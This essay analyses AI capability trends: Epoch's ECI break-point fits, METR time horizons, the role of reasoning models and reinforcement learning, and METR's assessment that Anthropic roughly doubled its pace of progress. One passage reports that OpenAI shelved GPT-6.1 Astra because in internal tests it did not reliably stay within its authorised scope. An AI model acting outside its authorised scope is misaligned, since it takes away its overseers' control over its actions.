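A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust, so Epoch compared the two using AIC, a score that penalises each extra number. The bent line scored better by 5.2, which means the evidence favours it by a factor of e^(5.2/2), or about 13. On BIC, a stricter score, the factor was about 6. Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence for a data set of only 17 points, but it calls for caution because in Ho and colleagues' simulations, a search for the best break date often found a doubling that had not happened.

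The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the end of the interval for the break. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the break seems to have come too early.

The requirement that the lines meet probably explains most of this. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found rates of 14 and 6 points a year. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-mini came out. Because it is steeper by about 7.8 points a year, the two lines, extended backwards, cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A method that allows a change in slope but no jump would put the change near that crossing, months before o1-mini came out.

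One data point may have made the date of the break earlier still. The analysis that found the April break lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. Epoch's later table lists two versions of that model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, so the earlier analysis seems to have paired the September version's score with the May date.

The rate before the break depends heavily on the starting date. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 until just before o1-mini's release, the frontier rose 3.8 points in 18 months, or 2.5 points a year. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 gives about 4.6 points a year, and Epoch's fit, which goes back to December 2021, gives 8.3. The figure of 6 comes from a line that continues to February 2025 and so includes models such as GPT-4.5 that were well behind the frontier when they came out. The speed-up could be less than twofold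 or more than fivefold, depending on which of these is used as the old rate.

Newer scores support the later rate. Starting from GPT-5, which is fixed at 150 in every edition of the index, the frontier would reach 167.6 by 9 November 2026 at 14 points a year, 169.4 at 15.5 and 160.4 at 8.3. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4 and the next-best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 169.8. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two faster rates give 165.0 and 166.6 for that date.

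Only Fable 5.2 is far from either line. Adding it and GPT-6 Astra to the 13 records in Epoch's fit raises the slope slightly, from 14.2 points a year to about 15.4. The two new scores come from later editions of the index, so they aren't exactly comparable with the older ones.

### Eight curves and four measures

Progress could also have sped up gradually rather than at a break, in which case the rate should still be rising. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are numbers to fit.

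| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump allowed between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break if BIC favours it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
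| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at time t₀ |

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The mathematics index combined school competition problems with the much harder FrontierMath.

Flexible curves can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on scores left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to the earliest scores, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors, then added the next score and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch measured errors at several distances, from the next release to a year ahead, and had decided beforehand to use six months as its main test.

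On three of the four measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. But on each of these three measures, some upward-bending curves forecast about as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch assigned models to each line after seeing how they turned out. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that a second line was about to begin.

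The choice between a split and a smooth curve affects forecasts more than it affects the description of past progress. If the rate had climbed evenly from 6 points a year in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and kept climbing at the same pace, it would reach 18 in 2026 and 22 in 2027. Under the split, it would stay at 14 in both years.

The records since September 2024 slightly favour the split over the smooth curve. The ECI frontier rose at almost the same rate before GPT-5 as from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, about 15 points a year. The smooth curve implies that the later rate would be about 3.5 points a year higher. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2, so the smooth curve missed by only about one and a half standard errors. The jump to Fable 5.2 then shifted the evidence back towards the smooth curve.

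WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line forecast it best, but its scores from before reasoning models cover only about a year. Suppose that year contained seven record scores, each scattered around the trend by the equivalent of 4 ECI points, which is more than the ECI's scatter but not surprising for a single benchmark. The standard error of the early rate would then be about 4.5 points a year. A speed-up of 8 points a year, like the ECI's, would be less than two standard errors, so the test could easily have missed it.

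The other three measures agree, but they rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately trained models for both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three results are therefore closer to one finding about checkable work than to three independent findings about AI in general.

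### Time horizons

METR's doubling time gets shorter the later the period starts.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These periods overlap, so the 131-day figure averages a slow 2023 with two much faster years. Periods that don't overlap show the change more clearly. The horizons below come from METR's older task suite, as reproduced by Epoch AI.

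| From | To | Horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.15 to 5.4 minutes | 198 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 5.4 to 22 minutes | 267 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 22 to 289 minutes | 118 |

The pattern resembles the ECI's, with slow progress after GPT-4 and fast progress from the first reasoning models onward. Epoch searched for the break and placed it in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%, less than these figures suggest. Older models probably explain part of the difference, because including GPT-3 and the jump to GPT-4 in the baseline makes the old rate look faster and the speed-up smaller.

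Some of the drop to 89 days comes from how METR measures. Costa estimated that the new task suite widens differences between models by about 21%, so the doubling time would be 108 days on the old suite. METR also corrected its estimates in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled about seven times over the period used to calculate the 89-day figure. If the cut grew from zero to 20% over that period, it alone would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 93 days. With both adjustments, the doubling time is about 113 days, still only slightly more than half of seven months.

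The comparison with 2019 has another weakness. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the old suite on the new one. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. The new tests therefore don't cover the earliest part of the trend.

We can't tell from 2026 measurements whether the fast rate has continued. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets.

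| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released 73 days apart, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold, doubling about every 57 days. The 80% horizon grew 1.4-fold, doubling every 142 days. Both figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. An observer that winter could have reported either an acceleration or a slowdown from the 89-day pace, depending on which horizon they followed.

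Estimates over a longer period are still very uncertain. GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours on the new suite, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, which implies a doubling about every 100 days. But the interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 44 days to about ten months.

METR has also published little since then. According to Metavert, the last update to METR's data came on 8 May, and METR says it may measure models late or skip them because of limited capacity. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes a need for much longer tasks. The time horizon is good evidence of a speed-up in 2024, but until METR has those tasks, it provides little evidence about the pace of progress in late 2026.

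The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks their performance on hacking tasks over time. Its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that recent results were above the trend since 2024. It also found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, much faster than the earlier doubling time of seven months.

Success at hacking is easy to check, because the model either breaks in or doesn't. The result therefore fits the pattern Epoch found in mathematics and programming and doesn't show that progress sped up elsewhere. The best closed models may also have pulled ahead in this area. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models trail them by six to seven months on cybersecurity, compared with about four months on the overall ECI. That larger gap could also arise if open-weight developers cared less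 about hacking.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate to explain a change in pace, and comparisons between closely related models give the clearest evidence. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary model V3 and released it 25 days later. R1 scores 139.7 in Epoch AI's table, 6.6 points above V3's 133.1. That gain is about a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models, and by Epoch's estimates R1 took only 18% more computing power in total. In July 2025, Alibaba released reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. But a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 scored only a point higher than the ordinary version from December 2024.

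These pairs explain the jump of nearly 5 points in September 2024 well, but not why progress stayed fast afterwards, since a company can add reasoning to its models only once. The gain from reasoning may also depend on the task. METR measured a time horizon of 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1, which is about half a doubling. A gain of 6.6 ECI points would normally correspond to more than one doubling.

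The leading explanation for the higher rate is that developers kept increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning from a very low starting point. Suppose a company starts from the ratio that was usual until late 2024, 100 units of computing power for pre-training to 1 for reinforcement learning, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the model by the same amount.

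| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase costs almost nothing, and the next is affordable. After that, each further gain costs about ten times as much as the last, so progress should slow unless budgets grow just as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

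The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the ECI had shown no slowdown by November 2026, more than two years after the first reasoning models. Developers may have started from an even lower base than the example assumes, or found ways to get more from each unit of computing power. They may also have moved on to another source of gains, such as larger base models. In that case, the steady rate since 2024 would be a series of temporary boosts that happened to come close together. That rate could last for years, or end when no new boost follows.

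Epoch AI is cautious about attributing the gains to reasoning alone. Over the same few months, developers also began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning in general. These changes came too close together for a graph of scores to show the effect of each.

A less flattering explanation is that developers got better at training for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. WeirdML supports this, since its tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions developers usually train for. Progress is also uneven between subjects. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, six points above its score on software engineering.

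Results for Fable 5.2 are similarly mixed. In Zvi's list, the score for a team of Claude agents rose from 21% to 35% on turning a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The score on legal work rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and the score on a test of physicians' tasks fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result concerns how good the models are now, and they could still be approaching the standard quickly.

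Some gains are hard to attribute to training for the test. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Winning a game is still checkable work, but it is very different from competition mathematics. Training for what is measured probably makes the speed-up look larger and more general than it was, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

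### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a new rate?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model was about six months' progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months earlier. But Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model at about 161 on Epoch's scale, which was roughly on trend.

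The two results seem to conflict, and Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so the two results did not come from separate measurements of Mythos.

The size of the jump also depends on whether Mythos is compared with Anthropic's earlier models or with the whole field. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on Epoch's index, about 2 points below the trend line for the field at the time. A score of 161 for Mythos would be about 1.5 points above the line. Anthropic could therefore make a very large jump by its own standards and still land close to the field's trend. Todd himself wrote that Anthropic might simply have caught up.

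He offered three other explanations. Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. AI might have started learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. Or AI might have sped up Anthropic's research so much that the company was progressing three times as fast.

Todd thought the research explanation unlikely. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt's estimate was closer to 1.6 times. Research also needs computing power, so Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold increase in productivity would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details private. Todd thought the more likely explanation was either a combination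 of chance and catching up or an unusually large training run.

If this was a one-off jump, later records will stay a constant distance above the old trend, but if the rate of progress has changed, the gap will grow. The forecasts below extend a line through the 11 pre-Mythos records, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro. The line rises 13.4 points a year.

| Record | Release date | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
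|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 161.7 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.1 | 162.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 164.3 | 166 | +1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 166.7 | 173.4 | +6.7 |

If the field's rate of progress had doubled when Anthropic announced Mythos, the gap should have been about 5.5 points by the time of GPT-6 Astra. It was 1.7, and it had not grown since April. Until September, the evidence favoured a small one-off jump or no change, since differences of 1 or 2 points are close to the usual scatter. Fable 5.2 made a doubled rate more plausible, because that rate would predict a gap of about 8 points by November. But one score isn't enough to tell a new rate from another jump, and Epoch changed how it calculates the index five days before Fable 5.2 came out, so part of the gap may come from the new method.

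The evidence for a faster rate is stronger for Anthropic's models than for the field as a whole. The company's best ECI score rose 14.4 points a year from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. It then rose about 18 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1, or about 24 points a year if measured from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2. Some of that rise was catching up, since Opus 4.5 trailed the best model by 3 points, but catching up doesn't explain Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over the next-best model.

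A bigger model is also a less convincing explanation this time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than Fable 5.1's and output up to 30% faster. A model several times larger would probably be slower and more expensive, although prices also depend on competition and the cost of chips.

If the rate of progress doubled in April 2026, the frontier would be about 13 points above the pre-Mythos trend line by April 2027. If Fable 5.2 was instead another one-off jump, the gap should still be about 7 points.

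## What do public releases leave out?

Public graphs of AI progress date each model by its launch and omit models that companies never release. On 5 November 2026, METR published a finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress, based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The public ECI frontier had shown no such change by September.

### From the end of training to a public launch

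A company's staff usually use a new model before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR identifies only by codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It released its next flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. It is unclear from the codenames whether Fable 5.2 is a version of Model 4. If it is, the public got it at most ten weeks after its training finished.

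Some models go to selected outsiders before the public. For example, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The public did not get a comparable model until 63 days after the announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Leaving out Mythos Preview hardly changes the ECI frontier. Its estimated score was 161, so it would have led for only 16 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed it. The omission affects Anthropic's own trend much more, because the company's best public models before Fable 5 scored between 155 and 158 that spring.

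Other models never reach the public. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A graph of public releases goes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI made no progress in between or built a model it decided not to release.

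Adding unreleased models to a graph can cause a different error if they are dated differently from public ones. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year and the company releases each one two months after training ends. If the graph dates public models by launch and the newest, unreleased one by the end of training, a year's progress will seem to have taken ten months, and the company will appear to gain 18 points a year.

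### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens. Zvi lists the data they could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances.

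METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a headline estimate of double the earlier pace, but only for well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff on the project thought a doubling was likely, though they still disagreed. The range of 1.3 to 3 times is also a judgement.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is barely a speed-up, to 2.9.

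METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and seldom made advances on its own.

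The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by as much. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

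Anthropic had already published lower estimates, including an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's interval, so adding those models did more to confirm the speed-up than to change its estimated size.

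*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a larger difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

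### How much weight the assessment can bear

Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

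ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He also acknowledged a commercial reason for secrecy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on its pace of progress and its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

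AECI is also limited by the kinds of task it includes. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could have continued at the old rate. METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI had sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

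The old rate may also have been unusually low, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speed-up. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than other companies did. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic sped up by less than the main estimate suggests.

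### Do the public models show only a jump?

In the sceptical case Zvi describes, Anthropic's public scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He considered this case valid until METR added the unreleased models. Epoch AI's scores provide a way to test the claim about Anthropic's public scores.

Seven public Claude models each set a new company best between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A line fitted through their scores rises 13.2 points a year, and the scores are typically about 1.2 points above or below it. Here is how far later models scored above an extension of that line.

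| Model | Release | ECI | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 166 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 173.4 | 11.4 |

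The sceptics' account fits well up to September. Fable 5 was six points above the line, and Fable 5.1 was only half a point further above it twelve weeks later. Mythos Preview would have been nearly seven points above it in April, so the jump came two months before the public could see it. Anthropic found the same pattern on its own index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models, while Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only about 1 point above.

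A single jump doesn't explain Fable 5.2's score. Either Anthropic made a second large jump within seven months of the first, or its rate of progress had increased. The scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 come from later editions of the ECI, but that difference probably doesn't explain all of the extra five points. METR therefore had evidence against a one-off jump before there was any in public scores, which came out within a week of its report.

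A jump and a faster rate can also occur together. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) presents versions of METR's AECI graph redrawn with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one fits the published data well. The ratio was 1.69 if the faster rate began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. The speed-up is substantial even after accounting for the jump, but dprkay cautions that the error bars are so large that the apparent pattern could be noise.

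Simple comparisons of Claude scores are much less stable than these fits. Between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best public score rose 12.9 points a year. The rate after Sonnet 4.5 depends on which model is used as the endpoint.

| From Sonnet 4.5 to | Points a year | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 22.8 | 1.8 times |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
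| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 18.0 | 1.4 times |

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart, but moving the endpoint from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 changes the estimated speed-up from modest to large. Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5, so ending there adds six weeks and no progress. Even with Fable 5 as the endpoint, Epoch's 90% interval for its score is consistent with a rate of about 18 to 27 points a year.

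The earlier rate also depends on the starting point. Starting from Claude 2 in July 2023, or from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeps it between 12 and 14 points a year. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Sonnet 4.5, it was only 8.6 points a year. Against that baseline, progress up to Fable 5 was 2.6 times as fast.

### Why the frontier can stay straight

A company that trails the leader can speed up a lot without affecting the frontier. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 both set records for the whole field, so Anthropic's best score and the frontier rose by the same 36 points between those releases, or 15.8 a year. Anthropic's line bends because the company fell behind in between and then recovered.

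When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it was about 5 points below Epoch's trend line for the frontier. Fable 5 was half a point above that line. Anthropic gained 22.4 points a year between the two releases, of which about 14 matched the field's growth and about 8 came from closing the gap. The speed-up is also smaller when measured against the field's earlier pace. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's later pace was about 1.5 times the field's earlier pace, compared with 1.7 times its own earlier pace.

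Responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and its models then led the field. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may simply have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The writer asks why AI assistants should get credit for Anthropic's speed-up when nobody credited them with OpenAI's.

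Epoch's scores support the claim about OpenAI. OpenAI's best score rose only 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then 15.6 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. The second rate is far more than double the first, though GPT-4 is a high starting point for the first period.

Anthropic's first reasoning model fits the argument less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model, released four months earlier, a jump similar to the one OpenAI got from its first reasoning models. But Anthropic's progress then slowed for seven months, while OpenAI's stayed fast. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic must have adopted reasoning in February 2025 but not learned how to keep improving it, or not spent enough on it, until late that year. That is possible, and the redacted evidence might settle the question. According to dprkay, one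 Anthropic researcher in METR's report favoured an explanation that the public version describes only as a redacted non-AI factor.

METR's account is compatible with part of this, since METR also thought that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026. Both accounts can be right only if the boost from reinforcement learning faded as AI assistance grew, or if Anthropic sped up further during 2026. The second possibility is close to dprkay's view that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that old rate only recently.

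### Telling catch-up from general acceleration

Catching up can mean closing a gap or adopting a better method late. If Anthropic was only closing a gap, for instance by copying what had worked elsewhere, its pace should fall back towards the field's 14 or 15 points a year once it leads. If it adopted a method that lets it improve faster for years, it could pull ahead at its new pace. The frontier's pace would then rise too, but only once. Fable 5.2's lead of 3.6 points over the next-best model counts against the first explanation but is consistent with the second.

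If the acceleration is general, it should also appear at OpenAI and Google, which use their own models for research. OpenAI's best score rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the same pace as before. Google's rose about 13 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and about 17 from there to Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. That increase could easily be chance, because there are so few models and the scores come from several editions of the index. Based on the public scores so far, the speed-up seems to be mostly Anthropic's. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so its internal progress may have been faster than its releases suggest.

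The shape of Anthropic's trend over the next year would help to distinguish between the causes. If the cause was a late switch to better methods, the trend should steepen once and then continue in a straight line. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless something such as a shortage of computing power holds it back. METR saw no clear sign of such a bottleneck within the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident.

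Hiring makes this test harder. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a factor, and one considered it the biggest. More researchers could raise the rate year after year without any help from AI, so the test also needs figures for staff and computing power alongside the scores. METR saw both but could publish little of what it learned.

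Todd proposes a separate test using revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, partly because it was taking market share. Once Anthropic earns most of the industry's revenue, it will have much less share left to take, so Todd would count growth still close to its longer-term rate of tenfold a year as acceleration for AI as a whole. If its growth instead falls to OpenAI's rate, the earlier surge was mostly catch-up. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many customers a company has the computing power to serve, so revenue growth is better evidence about demand for AI than about the pace of research.

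A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google would be more direct, because METR could compare internal scores, dated by when each model finished training, across companies with different release policies. If only Anthropic's rate had doubled, the likely reason would be its methods or staff. Similar increases at companies with equally capable internal models would strengthen the case that AI was speeding up research generally.

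## Could the impression of a plateau be right?

In June 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4. He took this back the following January in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, after OpenAI announced o3. But he was largely right about the months he described, when the ECI frontier rose slowly.

Benchmark scores have risen quickly since late 2024, so anyone who still sees a plateau is either mistaken or noticing something that benchmarks miss. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* gives a general reason to take the second possibility seriously. Psychologists try to gather evidence that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Few AI benchmarks report such evidence, and most consist of tasks that their designers hope are relevant.

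### Success half the time

In METR's best-known graph, a model gets credit for tasks that it completes only half the time. Marcus objected to this in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), after the result for Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed many people on social media. He considers unreliability the key problem with generative AI, and a 50% bar doesn't measure reliability.

Claude Opus 4.5's results had seemed to prove his point months earlier. On METR's original task suite, it had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. That was about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so someone who needed the work done right four times out of five had apparently gained almost nothing.

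Some gap between the two horizons follows from the curve METR fits. If h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls with task length, the horizon at a success rate p is

h_p = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/k).

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a k of 0.6, the formula gives these lengths.

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

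If k stays constant as models improve, all four horizons double together, and people who need higher reliability get the same progress later. With a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after. If k falls, the horizons for higher reliability lag further and further behind the 50% horizon. The two original figures for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.4, so the worry was reasonable.

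Later measurements show the 80% horizon growing. On METR's newer suite, Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the apparent stall. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours. That is 3.7 times the figure for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released four and a half months before announcing Mythos. The 50% horizon grew at least 3.3-fold over the same period.

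These estimates are too uncertain to show which horizon grew faster, but even critics of METR's graph see similar trends in both. Witkin wrote in *Against the METR graph* that models improve at a similar rate at 80%, though from a much lower level, and Marcus agrees that the curve has the same general shape. Marcus also points out that METR's suite has plenty of room left at 80%. The 80% horizon should therefore stay measurable for longer than the 50% horizon, which has already reached the end of the suite.

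Marcus has a stronger point when he says that there is no data at 95% or 99% reliability. Such data would be hard to collect. A model that fails 1% of the time has a more than one-in-three chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. And if one task in 50 is faulty, even a perfectly reliable model can't score 99%. Reliability at this level could have stopped improving without METR's graph showing it.

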